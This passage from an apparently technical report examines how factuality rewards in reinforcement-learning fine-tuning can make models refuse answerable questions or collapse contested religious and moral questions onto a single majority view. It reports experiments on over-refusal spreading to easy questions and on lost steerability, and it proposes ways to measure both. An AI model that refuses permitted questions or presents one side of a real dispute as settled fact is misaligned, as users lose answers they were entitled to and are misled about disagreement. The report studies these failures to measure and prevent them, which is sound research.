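Here β is larger when the KL penalty is weaker. If the starting model in the 60/40 dispute states the majority view 60% of the time and the minority view 40%, the odds in favor of the majority view start at 1.5 to 1. The reward gap is 0.2 − (−0.2) = 0.4. With β at 10, the odds rise by a factor of exp(10 × 0.4) = exp(4), or about 55, to roughly 82 to 1. The majority view's share of these two assertions rises from 60% to about 99%.

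The next table applies the formula with β = 10 to a starting model that refuses 10% of the time and otherwise gives each view in proportion to the number of people who hold it.

| References | Reward | Leading view | Other views | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | Ternary | 96.4% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 60/40 | Binary | 98.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 40/30/20/10 | Ternary | 31.6% | 3.5% | 64.9% |
| 40/30/20/10 | Binary | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
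| Always the 60% view | Ternary | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Minority views nearly disappear in every row except the four-way split under the binary reward, where they fall from 54% of replies to 10%. In the four-way split under the ternary reward, the model refuses about two thirds of the time and usually states the leading view when it answers. A single model could therefore show both majority-view collapse and blanket abstention.

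The formula describes an ideal end point, so it should not be read as a forecast of a real training run. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, and developers stop training long before the model reaches the optimum. Still, the KL penalties in use can be very weak. Wei and colleagues set theirs to 0.001, which corresponds to a β of 1,000 in this notation. At that setting, a reward gap of only 0.01 would multiply the odds by about 22,000 at the optimum. (*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* also tested such narrowing in experiments, which a later section covers.)

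### An answer that lists every view

A model could avoid the choice between assertion and refusal by reporting who holds each position. Whether training encourages this depends on how the grader classifies the report:

- **Correct.** The report earns +1. It beats every other answer in both the 60/40 and the four-way disputes, and roughly ties with the majority view if the references always give that view.
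- **An abstention.** The report earns 0. It loses to the majority view in the 60/40 dispute and ties with "I don't know" in the four-way dispute.
- **Wrong.** The report earns −1, less than any of the single views earns on average in either dispute.

TruthRL's written instructions for its grader suggest that an answer that reports the disagreement would often be marked wrong. The grader must treat the reference as always correct, give no credit to self-contradictory answers, and be sceptical of anything that does not match exactly. If the reference is "not prescribed", an answer that says two schools prescribe the prayer and two do not fails to match, and the grader might also call it self-contradictory. The instructions could favour this kind of answer if the reference listed all four positions, because when the reference is a set, an answer must contain exactly the items in it. An answer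 of only "not prescribed" would then fail.

If the grader counts the report as an abstention, the report gets the same reward as a bare refusal, so training doesn't favor it. By the formula above, two answers with equal rewards keep their starting odds relative to each other. If the starting model refuses three times for every report it writes, the ideal trained model does the same. In practice the report would probably do worse, because it makes claims that the grader can check. If one report in ten credits a ruling to the wrong school and gets −1, the average reward for reports falls to −0.1, below the 0 for "I don't know".

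### What happened in training on factual questions

Wei and colleagues trained their models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three similar sets. The results below are averages over the four tests, in which the models answered without retrieved documents. Every answer is correct, wrong or an abstention, so the abstention rate is 100% minus the other two rates.

| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Implied abstention |
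|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None (prompt only) | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Binary reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ternary reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | None (prompt only) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B | Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | Ternary reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The binary reward almost eliminated "I don't know", and the ternary reward made it the most common reply of both models, as the threshold implies for models that are usually wrong when they guess. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps of reasoning, Qwen's abstention rate reached 91.1% under the ternary reward, while its correct answers fell from 7.9% to 3.6%. When the researchers supplied retrieved documents, a guess was more likely to be right, and Qwen's average abstention rate under the ternary reward fell to 47.8%.

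Question format may also affect whether a model answers or refuses. On CRAG questions that name the possible answers, such as "Which is larger, A or B?", the Llama model trained with the ternary reward abstained only 14.6% of the time. Many moral questions also offer two options, which would tend to keep *p* above the threshold.

Wei and colleagues also kept the ternary reward but switched to a grader that accepted an answer only if its text matched the reference, so it rejected many correct answers that used different words. The Llama model trained with the original grader answered 56.6% of CRAG questions correctly and abstained on 24.0%. The model trained with the strict grader got essentially none correct and abstained on 96.4%. This is the clearest demonstration that the grader can push a model into refusing, which becomes the safe choice when correct answers are rejected unpredictably.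 References that switch between schools of law might have a similar effect, though no one appears to have tested that.

Larger penalties have also produced more refusals. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles. Without a penalty, the model was wrong about 15% of the time and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1 to 5, errors fell below 2%, and it abstained on 5 to 10% of easy puzzles and 60 to 95% of hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything. With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles jumped to 97% around step 80 of training and fell back to 10% by step 300, so a test around step 80 would have overstated how often the final model abstained on them.

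All these tasks have answers that informed people accept. A model that abstains on them usually lacks knowledge or can't solve the problem, and the reward is supposed to discourage it from hiding that. The results support the threshold arithmetic, but they don't show what a model trained this way says about the funeral prayer or the daughter's duty.

In the closest test, Pan and colleagues trained models with TruthRL's ternary reward and asked them controversial questions for which abstaining counted as the right response. Qwen3-8B abstained on 91.7% of them and Llama-3.1-8B on 66.5%. The reward may not be responsible for these rates, because Pan and colleagues did not report results for the untrained models. Qwen also abstained on 91.7% when trained with R-Tuning, a method that uses examples to teach models to say "I don't know". The scores combine bare refusals with other replies that the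 judge classed as abstentions.

### Refusals that spread to easy questions

A model uses the same parameters to answer all questions, so learning to refuse one type can change how it treats another, although this section has so far treated each question's threshold separately. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, studied training sets on which answering every question loses points on average. On such sets, the quickest way for a model to raise its score is to become less willing to answer anything. Once it rarely answers, it has few successes to learn from, and the KL penalty's pull back towards the starting model also weakens.

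Researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard trivia. For 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94 to 97% of the time, so it had retained the answers. In a control run that removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A larger, 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten steps. It partly recovered after more than 6,000 steps, reaching an average answering probability of 0.65.

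Disputed questions with unpredictable reference answers could have the same effect as the hard trivia in this experiment. The model would lose points on "Is the absent funeral prayer prescribed?" and might then also refuse "What does the Hanafi school say about it?", which has a clear answer. It could learn to refuse every question this way. But Che and colleagues built their training mixture to meet the conditions for collapse, and they made the model choose between answering and refusing with its first word. They did not test refusals in ordinary prose or any contested questions.

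They also found that larger penalties can fail with GRPO when most samples are refusals. Suppose seven of eight samples are refusals and one is an assertion. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which grows with the penalty, so the assertion's advantage is +2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the size of the penalty. This returns the effective threshold to 50%. A developer might choose a penalty of 4 so that a model refuses unless it is 80% likely to match the reference. But once refusals dominate, training would again favour asserting a view that matches 60% of references.

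TruthRL avoids this distortion because its penalty is already 1. Che and colleagues suggest that it also avoided runaway refusal because its training questions may have been easy enough that answering scored better than refusing. This explanation is less convincing for the tests without retrieval, where the Qwen model trained with the binary reward answered nearly every CRAG question and got only 35.3% right. If the training questions were similar, answering all of them would have lost points.

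### Stating the scoring rule in the question

Another approach is to tell the model how its answer will be scored and let it decide whether to answer. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tests Kalai and colleagues' proposal for doing this. The question comes with a threshold *t*, and the model earns 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and *t* for abstaining. It should therefore answer only if its chance of being correct is above *t*. Moon reports that in Kalai and colleagues' own case study, four leading models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored lower than a model that always abstained.

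Moon tried the rule on 12 versions of small open models, using short factual questions. The prompt's wording affected abstention far more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained 20% of the time on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models more cautious, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the added line and by 5.5 points without it. With the line, abstention was already so high that it had little room to increase.

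Moon's models refused too readily, but Mohamadi and colleagues found the opposite in 11 leading models of 2025. They told the models that they could abstain and would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. On mathematics, medicine and science questions, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and still made errors on more than 10%. Neither group of models adjusted much to the stated stakes.

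Training on stated thresholds helped only partly. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should. But when Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words, both versions went back to answering about 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.75, up from 5% or less.

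Even a model that followed the rule perfectly would have trouble with contested questions, because the rule does not define "correct". A Shafi'i scholar may be nearly certain that the absent funeral prayer is prescribed and also know that half of the graders would disagree. With a threshold of 0.75, the scholar should answer if "correct" means true by the school's reasoning, but abstain if it means matching an unknown reference answer. Changing the threshold cannot remove this ambiguity, but adding "according to the Shafi'i school" to the question does.

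## How to measure lost diversity and added refusals before and after training

A factuality reward can push a model towards stating the majority view as fact or towards refusing, so a test of its effects has to measure both in the same model before and after training. Researchers have already built most of the parts of such a test for other purposes.

### Sampling and sorting replies

A developer could run the test in five steps:

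1. Choose the questions before training starts, list the recognised positions on each with a source for every position, and record who drew up the list.
2. Ask the starting model each question many times, say 100, in separate conversations.
3. Sort the replies by type and note which positions each one gives.
4. Train the model, then repeat steps 2 and 3 with the same wording, system instructions, length limit and temperature (the setting that controls how much replies vary).
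5. Compare the two sets of replies question by question, then average the changes.

The sampling temperature has to be above zero. At zero, a model gives nearly the same reply to a question every time, so 100 samples contain little more information than one.

The types in step 3 are the four ways to reply to the funeral-prayer question: stating one view as fact, attributing one view to its school, presenting all views with attribution, and refusing. False attribution needs a separate label, because a reply that covers all four schools can still credit a ruling to the wrong one. Recording whether a reply endorses a view also helps, since a writer can describe both sides and then adopt one, as the Malaysian mufti's office did.

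The closest precedent is *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, by Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), who put 434 short controversial questions to Meta's open model Llama 2 and to its chat-trained version. They sampled five replies per question and used GPT-4 to sort each reply into "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The "other" group mixed off-topic text with replies that did not answer, so it cannot serve as a refusal rate. Five replies are also too few to describe the spread of answers to a single question.

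### Five measures and a worked example

The sorted replies support five measures:

- **Position entropy** describes how evenly the single-view replies spread over the positions. If *pᵢ* is the share of those replies that give position *i*, the entropy in bits is *H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*.
- **Effective number of positions** is 2 to the power of *H*. It is 1 if every single-view reply takes the same side, 2 if the replies split evenly between two sides and 4 if they split evenly among four.
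- **Coverage** is the share of recognised positions that a reply presents, averaged over all replies.
- **Refusal rate** is the share of replies that decline without reporting any position.
- **Steerability** is the share of replies that give a named position correctly when the user asks for it.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes three kinds of pluralism, two of which correspond to coverage and steerability. An "Overton-pluralistic" model outputs the whole range of reasonable responses, and a "steerable" one faithfully reflects a given perspective. The third kind, distributional pluralism, requires the model to give each answer about as often as a target population does. Entropy is related but measures only how spread out the answers are, so it would stay the same if a model switched from 80% "yes" to 80% "no".

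Suppose a developer asks a model the same yes-or-no moral question 100 times before training and 100 times after each of two different training runs. The counts below are invented, and every "yes" or "no" answer is stated as fact.

| | Before training | Collapsed model | Abstaining model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50 | 92 | 6 |
| No | 30 | 3 | 2 |
| Both views, attributed | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| Refusal | 5 | 3 | 90 |
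| Effective number of positions | 1.94 | 1.15 | 1.75 |
| Average coverage | 55% | 49.5% | 6% |
| Replies that mention the "no" view | 45% | 5% | 4% |

Before training, 80 replies take a side, 50 for one and 30 for the other. Shares of 50/80 = 0.625 and 30/80 = 0.375 give an entropy of 0.954 bits and an effective number of 1.94. The collapsed model's effective number falls to 1.15, which is a clear warning. The abstaining model's falls only to 1.75, even though it refuses nine times in ten, because the calculation leaves out refusals.

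Coverage doesn't reveal the other failure. A reply that gives either of two views covers half of them, so the collapsed model's coverage falls by only 5.5 points. Its refusal rate doesn't reveal the collapse either, since it falls from 5% to 3%. Counting replies that mention the "no" view reveals both failures but doesn't show which one occurred. A developer therefore needs both the effective number and the refusal rate, and preferably all four counts.

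Calculating entropy over all four rows of counts doesn't solve the problem. The effective numbers would be 3.13, 1.44 and 1.52, so the two failures would look much the same. A model that always reported both views would score 1, the lowest possible value. Lake and colleagues calculated entropy over all four groups and found it was lower in the chat model, which also gave "both" more often. A drop in entropy can therefore mean that a model has started reporting disagreement.

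A high effective number isn't a goal in itself. A model that tells half its users "prescribed" and the other half "not prescribed" scores 2, although each user sees one side's ruling presented as fact. The measure is undefined for a model that always reports every view, because such a model gives no single-view replies to count.

Steerability measures whether a model can still give the views it no longer offers without being prompted, which the counts in the table don't show. The developer can add "according to the Shafi'i school" to the funeral-prayer question and check the ruling. If the collapsed model still answers correctly, training has changed its default answer but left the knowledge in place. Each school's score should be reported separately, because an average of 75% could mean perfect scores for three schools and zero for the fourth.

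The abstaining model's effective number is imprecise because it rests on only eight replies. Six of them say "yes", so the 95% confidence interval for the share of "yes" is about 41% to 93%, and the effective number could be anywhere from 1.3 to 2. At that refusal rate, the developer would need about 1,250 samples to collect 100 single-view replies.

The developer should also calculate entropy for each question before averaging. *IslamicMMLU* includes 800 multiple-choice questions with four correct options, one for each Sunni school. A model with no preference would choose each school about 25% of the time, and a chi-squared test shows whether a model's choices differ from that by more than chance. This is a good way to find a default school, but a model could choose each school for 200 questions and still give the same school's ruling every time it was asked a particular question.

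### What counts as abstaining

Researchers disagree about whether reporting several views is a way of abstaining. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as refusing to answer but treats it as a spectrum. Its five kinds of abstaining expression include giving multiple perspectives without expressing a preference. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as a judge. For subjective questions, it instructs the judge to accept as abstention a reply that says there is no single objective answer, and such a reply may also offer several perspectives.

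By this broad definition, the model in the worked example abstains 20% of the time before training, because the 15 replies that attribute both views count as abstentions along with the 5 refusals. After training, the collapsed model abstains 5% of the time and the abstaining model 92%. A developer who wanted fewer refusals could see the drop from 20% to 5% and conclude that training had helped, even though most of the drop came from losing the replies that described the disagreement.

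The broad definition suits Kirichenko and colleagues' purpose. They wanted to know whether models avoid definitive answers to questions that don't have one, so a reply that sets out both sides counts. But the resulting number is not a refusal rate, and neither are Pan and colleagues' figures for controversial questions.

A definition of abstention can also be too narrow. Atif and colleagues counted a model as abstaining if it output "I don't know". This was reasonable for their test because the prompt asked for those words, but it would miss a free-form refusal such as "Please ask a scholar".

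Some replies open like a refusal and then report the competing views, such as "I can't issue a ruling, but the Hanafi and Maliki schools do not prescribe the prayer, while the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools do." A program that searches for "I can't" would count this reply as a refusal, even though it attributes a position to each of the four schools. If a developer publishes the count for each type of reply, readers can apply either definition of refusal.

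### When the answer format causes refusals

Counting a model's choices among fixed options such as "yes", "no" and "unknown" would be easier, but including "unknown" changes the result. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three commercial models logic problems whose answer was always "true" or "false". When they added "unknown" as an option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. When the researchers removed that option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the problems they had marked "unknown".

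Replacing "unknown" with "Cerulean" or "Triangular" produced nearly as many abstentions, and one model's response described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Moving the option within the list changed the abstention rate by at most 4.1 points. Adding "unknown" to ordinary four-option questions had little effect. Many contested normative questions resemble the true-or-false format because they ask whether something is allowed, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on them.

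Training can make a model more likely to choose an abstention option. In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Rath (2026) studied small models trained on a larger model's answers, with examples of refusals added to some of the training data. One of these models answered 75% of a set of school science questions correctly when it had four options. When "Cannot be determined" was added as a fifth option, the model chose it 95% of the time, up from 14% before training, and its accuracy fell to 4%. The five-option test alone would have made the model seem not to know the material.

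A test of a factuality reward should rely mainly on free-form questions, because people usually ask chatbots questions that way. Multiple-choice versions with and without an "unknown" option can be an additional check. If refusals rise only when that option is present, the reward has probably taught the model to choose it and may not have changed how the model answers ordinary users.

### Benchmarks that count perspectives

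Measuring coverage requires a list of positions and a way to decide whether a reply presents them. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) got both from people who hold the views. In the study, 1,208 participants in the United States each answered three questions from a set of 60 on politics, religion, family and other value-laden subjects. They wrote down their own view, voted on other people's statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well replies from eight models represented that view. The researchers grouped participants by their votes and counted a group's position as covered if its members gave the reply an average of at least 4. On average, each model covered between 35% and 41% of positions.

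Weighting positions by popularity makes the score a poor test for majority-view collapse, because a model can lose every minority view and still score well. On gun control, the study found six positions, and about 61% of participants held the most common one, that laws should be stricter. A reply that represented only this position would score 1/6, or 17%, if all positions counted equally, but about 61% if each were weighted by its share of participants. Poole-Dayan and colleagues offer the weighted version for questions with many rare views.

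A representative sample of one country wouldn't work for the funeral prayer. Each question in the study went to about 60 people, and a group that size would include very few followers of the Shafi'i school, if any. A developer would have to recruit from each school or take the positions from its legal texts. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues quote it, counts an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Both readings of the Najashi report would qualify on the evidence, but counting popular agreement could also let in a widely believed medical myth.

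Coverage on its own also rewards a model for adding views that nobody holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs it with validity:

- coverage = recognised positions in the reply ÷ all recognised positions
- validity = recognised positions in the reply ÷ all positions in the reply

A reply that describes all four schools but invents a fifth has 100% coverage and 80% validity. A reply that gives only the Hanafi ruling has 25% coverage and 100% validity. A reward that penalises errors could easily raise validity while lowering coverage, since the safest way to avoid inventing a position is to mention fewer positions.

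Asking people whether a reply is neutral is no substitute for measuring coverage, because the two can diverge. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with ratings of political slant from another study and found that models with better coverage tended to look more slanted (a correlation of −0.41). This is plausibly because a bland reply can offend no one while leaving out most of what people think. The comparison used only seven models and 15 questions, so the correlation is uncertain.

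*PERSPECTRA* tests how well a model reads perspectives, so it is more useful for choosing a grader than for testing the trained model. It contains 762 opinions on 100 topics from Kialo, a debate website, and GPT-4o rewrote each opinion five ways in the style of Reddit comments. Models have to count the opinions in a passage, match rewritten arguments to their originals, and judge which side a mixed passage favours. They tended to count too many viewpoints and misread concessions, in which a writer grants one point before arguing for another. A grader that counts too many viewpoints would overstate how many views an answer covers, and one that misreads concessions might misread "Some jurists prescribe the prayer, but it is not prescribed."

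The topics also show that measured diversity depends heavily on what counts as one position. Each topic, such as whether the Marvel universe is better than DC's, has between 4 and 18 opinions but only two sides, for and against. A developer who counts arguments will get a much larger effective number of positions than one who counts rulings, so developers have to use the same list of positions before and after training.

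### Controls

Any further training can alter a model's habits, so some change would appear even without a factuality reward. The most important control is a second training run from the same starting model, with the same prompts and number of steps but a different reward, such as one for clear formatting. Rath used a similar control. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, chose "Cannot be determined" on 3.5% of one set of science questions before training and 16.5% after learning from a larger model. A copy trained on human-written answers to the same prompts chose it 20.1% of the time, so the increase was not specific to the larger model's answers.

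A model's replies vary from one run to the next even without training. When Rath sampled one model twice, 27% of its refusals on questions about social stereotypes turned into stereotyped answers in the second run. For two other models, the figure was below 1%. A developer should therefore sample the starting model twice and treat the difference between the two runs as noise. Training with several random seeds also helps, since a single training run may be unusual.

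Settled moral questions, such as whether it is wrong to torture an animal for fun, are another control. They show whether a model has begun to avoid ethics as a subject, and whether a gain in coverage is real, because a model that presents two sides on everything would also present two sides on animal torture. MoralChoice, one of the datasets in AbstentionBench, has both scenarios with a generally accepted answer and ambiguous ones.

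Questions about ordinary facts show whether the reward improved accuracy and whether the model now refuses questions on all topics. "What does the Hanafi school say about the absent funeral prayer?" is a useful question between ordinary and contested ones, since it is about religion but has a checkable answer. If a model refuses both this question and the contested one but still answers questions about chemistry, it has probably learned to avoid religion.

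Wording can also change the results, as it did when Moon added one line to a prompt, so each contested question needs several wordings, including some that reverse its direction. A model that tends to say "yes" may agree both that the daughter must stay with her father and that she may leave him. With only one wording, its answer would look like a moral view. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models covered fewer perspectives when given a user's belief, and attributes this to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Some versions of each question should therefore include a user's opinion.

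The language of the question also affects how often a model refuses. In the test by Atif and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "I don't know" to 90% of questions in Arabic but only 20% in English, under a prompt that warned it against mistakes. The questions covered the same rulings, 48 in each language. A developer who tested only in English would have missed most of those refusals.

### Checking the grader

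With hundreds of questions and 100 replies to each, a language model will have to classify most of the replies, and its mistakes can look like effects of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that their judge matched human labels 88% of the time. It identified 83% of real abstentions, and 86% of the replies it labelled as abstentions really were. These figures imply that it mislabelled about 9% of ordinary answers as abstentions.

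Suppose a grader of refusals made errors at the same rates. For a model that really refuses 5% of the time, it would report:

0.05 × 0.83 + 0.95 × 0.09 ≈ 0.13

For a model that refuses 90% of the time it would report about 76%. The grader would more than double the first rate and understate the second, shrinking the apparent effect of training from 85 points to 63. A developer who knows the error rates can correct for them:

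true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The grader's error rates have to be measured on the same kinds of questions, using replies from both before and after training, because a trained model may write shorter or more hedged replies, which may be easier or harder to grade. The grader shouldn't be told which model wrote a reply or what the developer hopes to find. The AbstentionBench judge receives a label saying whether abstaining is the right response to each question. Its instructions include a warning that the label can be wrong, but the label could still affect its decisions in doubtful cases.

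Agreement between model graders and people can differ by language. Atif and colleagues measured it on FiqhQA with Krippendorff's alpha. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and values below about 0.67 are too low even for tentative conclusions. GPT-4o's agreement with human annotators was 0.77 in English and 0.68 in Arabic. The annotators' agreement with each other was also lower in Arabic, at 0.69 compared with 0.82 in English, so the task itself was partly responsible for the difficulty in Arabic. Claude 3.5 Haiku's agreement with the annotators was only 0.46 in Arabic.

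Atif and colleagues also note that their grading could mark a reply as only partly correct because it included extra relevant information. This would underrate a model that answers a question about one school and then explains the other schools' positions.

Human checkers can miss errors too. The FiqhQA team knew the Hanafi school best and corrected several entries where they noticed problems, so it is unclear how many errors remain in the entries for the other schools. The only reviewer for *IslamicMMLU* was a professor of comparative jurisprudence at Al-Azhar University in Cairo. He approved a reassuring 207 of the 213 questions he reviewed, and two of the three he rejected credited a ruling to the wrong school.

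For the funeral prayer, at least two people trained in each school should check a sample of the replies that describe that school's position, without seeing the grader's labels. They can judge whether "prescribed" fairly describes a prayer that their school only permits, a distinction an outsider might miss. Each school needs two reviewers because people who share a view can disagree about whether a reply represents it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that such disagreement affected their ratings from larger groups. If the Shafi'i reviewers disagree with far more of the grader's labels than the Hanafi reviewers do, grading errors may explain an apparent loss of Shafi'i answers.

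## Evidence that training narrows answers to the dominant view

Nobody appears to have run this before-and-after test on a model trained with a factuality reward. A full version needs a reward for matching a reference or retrieved evidence, questions on which informed people disagree, and a count of the positions the model gives before and after training. The nearest experiments each lack at least one of these. In order of how closely they bear on the claim, they are:

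1. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Jessica Dierking, Itai Shapira and Niclas Boehmer counted positions on questions of value before and after training. Their training signal was one side's values, not factuality.
2. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, applied a correctness reward to ethics and opinion questions. They measured how varied the model's reasoning text was, not which positions it reached.
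3. Fulay and colleagues used truth as the training signal and tested political statements, but only on reward models.
4. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, rewarded replies to moral dilemmas for meeting a checklist. They did not record which side the replies took.
5. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed one family of models through every training stage, including reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. They measured the variety of the text.
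6. Tests of finished models, such as the school-preference test in *IslamicMMLU*, can show a default but not which training produced it.

This section starts with *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, even though its training signal is not a factuality reward, because it counts the positions in answers. An experiment must do this to detect a collapse to the majority view.

### Correctness rewards on ethical questions

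Wang and colleagues wanted models to reason better about questions that look different from different standpoints. They first fine-tuned open models on reasoning that works through three roles with contrasting opinions, then applied GRPO with a reward for matching the dataset's answer. Their full method adds a bonus for varied text. They also ran a version without the bonus, whose reward is close to a factuality reward on contested questions.

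The correctness reward raised both the model's accuracy and the diversity of its text. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on ETHICS, a set of moral judgments, rose from 67.5% to 69.5%, and the diversity score rose from 82.2% to 85.4%. On GlobalOpinionQA, a set of opinion questions, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 47.2% and diversity from 85.6% to 87.5%. Both measures also rose with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

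However, this diversity score measures the vocabulary and structure of the reasoning. A model could consider the daughter, the father and the employer in different words each time and still always conclude that she must stay. The datasets are also a poor match for the problem. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* places ETHICS among datasets that test whether models agree with the population's consensus. In GlobalOpinionQA, the correct answer depends on whose role the model takes, so the answer is more like an attributed claim. A reward for correctly reporting what a particular group thinks need not penalize minority views.

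Zhang and colleagues used MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas with expert-written checklists. A reply's reward was the weighted share of desirable criteria it met minus the weighted share of undesirable ones, so a reply could score well on either side of a dilemma. They compared four common training methods, which push a model towards its highest-scoring answers, with FlowRL, which tries to keep a spread of good answers. They expected FlowRL to do better on moral questions, but DAPO, the best of the four common methods, beat it. DAPO raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B on real-world dilemmas from 0.37 to 0.67, compared with 0.61 for FlowRL. High-scoring replies were also closer together in meaning for moral dilemmas than for mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this kind of training does not inherently need methods that preserve diversity.

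Narrowing moral replies would do little harm if good ones really do resemble one another, but the comparison cannot establish this because it averages the scores of individual replies. Eight near-copies of one good reply would score as well as eight good replies that reach different conclusions. The clustering could also come from the checklists. If every good reply about the daughter has to discuss her career, her father's health and other possible carers, a reply telling her to go and one telling her to stay could look very similar.

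### Training a model towards one side

The experiments in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* used CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions. Each question offers two reasonable actions, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving the itinerary open. The questions cover six cultural-value dimensions:

- deference to authority or an equal voice for everyone
- individual choice or duty to the group
- predictability or tolerance of uncertainty
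- competition and status or care and quality of life
- long-term or short-term benefits
- enjoyment or restraint

The team trained a separate copy of the model towards each side of each dimension, for twelve runs per model and setting. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to reproduce a given answer, on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, only on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF only on Llama-3.1. All training questions were multiple-choice. The team kept every question about work and family out of training, along with a third of the questions on other topics.

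After SFT, Llama-3.1 chose the trained side on essentially all of the new questions. It did so on 99% of questions about work and family, which training had not covered, so it had learned a general preference rather than specific answers. Training could make either side the default on all six dimensions, even where the model had initially leaned the other way. This happened early in training, with only 219 to 254 training questions per dimension.

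The preference carried over to free-form answers, although the model had never trained on any. The team removed the answer options, asked the model to reply in its own words, and had another language model rate each reply from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 is fully on the trained side. The average rose from 4.00 to 6.09.

To imitate disagreement among annotators, the team reversed the preferred answer on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions. They trained reward models on these altered labels and used them for RLHF. This setup resembles the earlier example of reference answers taken from a survey on family duties. The table shows how often the trained models chose the majority side on new questions; 50% is balanced.

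| Labels favouring the majority side | Weakest reward pressure (β = 5) | Strongest reward pressure (β = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 92% |
| 75% (25% reversed) | 58% | 93% |
| 55% (45% reversed) | 47% | 70% |

With strong pressure, a three-to-one majority had the same effect as unanimous labels. The reward models seem to be responsible, because they scored the majority side higher on nearly all questions even when a quarter of the labels disagreed. The minority's labels had therefore lost almost all their influence before the chatbot's own training began.

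With 45% of labels reversed, the reward models were less consistent. Averaged over the twelve runs, they scored the majority side higher on about two thirds of new questions, close to the 70% in the table. The chatbot apparently took whichever side the reward model scored higher on each question, even if the difference was small. These percentages may not apply to a grader that compares answers directly with references, because it doesn't use a learned reward model.

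These experiments support one part of the argument about factuality rewards, that a consistently one-sided signal on contested questions can make one side dominant, including on topics outside the training data. They do not show that real factuality datasets contain such a signal. They also leave open whether the effect would persist if contested questions were a small share of the training data. All the training questions in a run concerned the same value, whereas a factuality dataset might contain a few contested questions among thousands about dates and places. The team ran each configuration only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

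### Losing the other view on request

A model that favours one side by default might still give the other when a user asks for it. To test this steerability, the team described one side as a principle and told the model to answer by it. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed each side when told to. A model that always gives the trained side's answer therefore scores zero, even though its answers match half of the instructions.

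The team also tested recognition by showing the model both answers and asking which one expressed a given side. This distinguishes a model that recognizes the right answer but refuses to give it from one that can't comply because it can't tell the answers apart. The table gives averages for Llama-3.1 on new questions.

| Measure | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
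|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both sides when asked | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes both sides' answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free-form default (4 is balanced) | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free-form replies to steering (7 is full compliance) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

One-sided training almost eliminated steerability on multiple-choice questions and also reduced recognition. On most questions where steering failed, recognition had failed too, so refusal explains only a small share of the lost steerability.

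The team then trained the collapsed models further on recognition questions alone, covering both sides. Recognition and steerability both recovered to over 90%, so the models had not permanently lost the ability to give the other view. Their default answers mostly stayed on the trained side.

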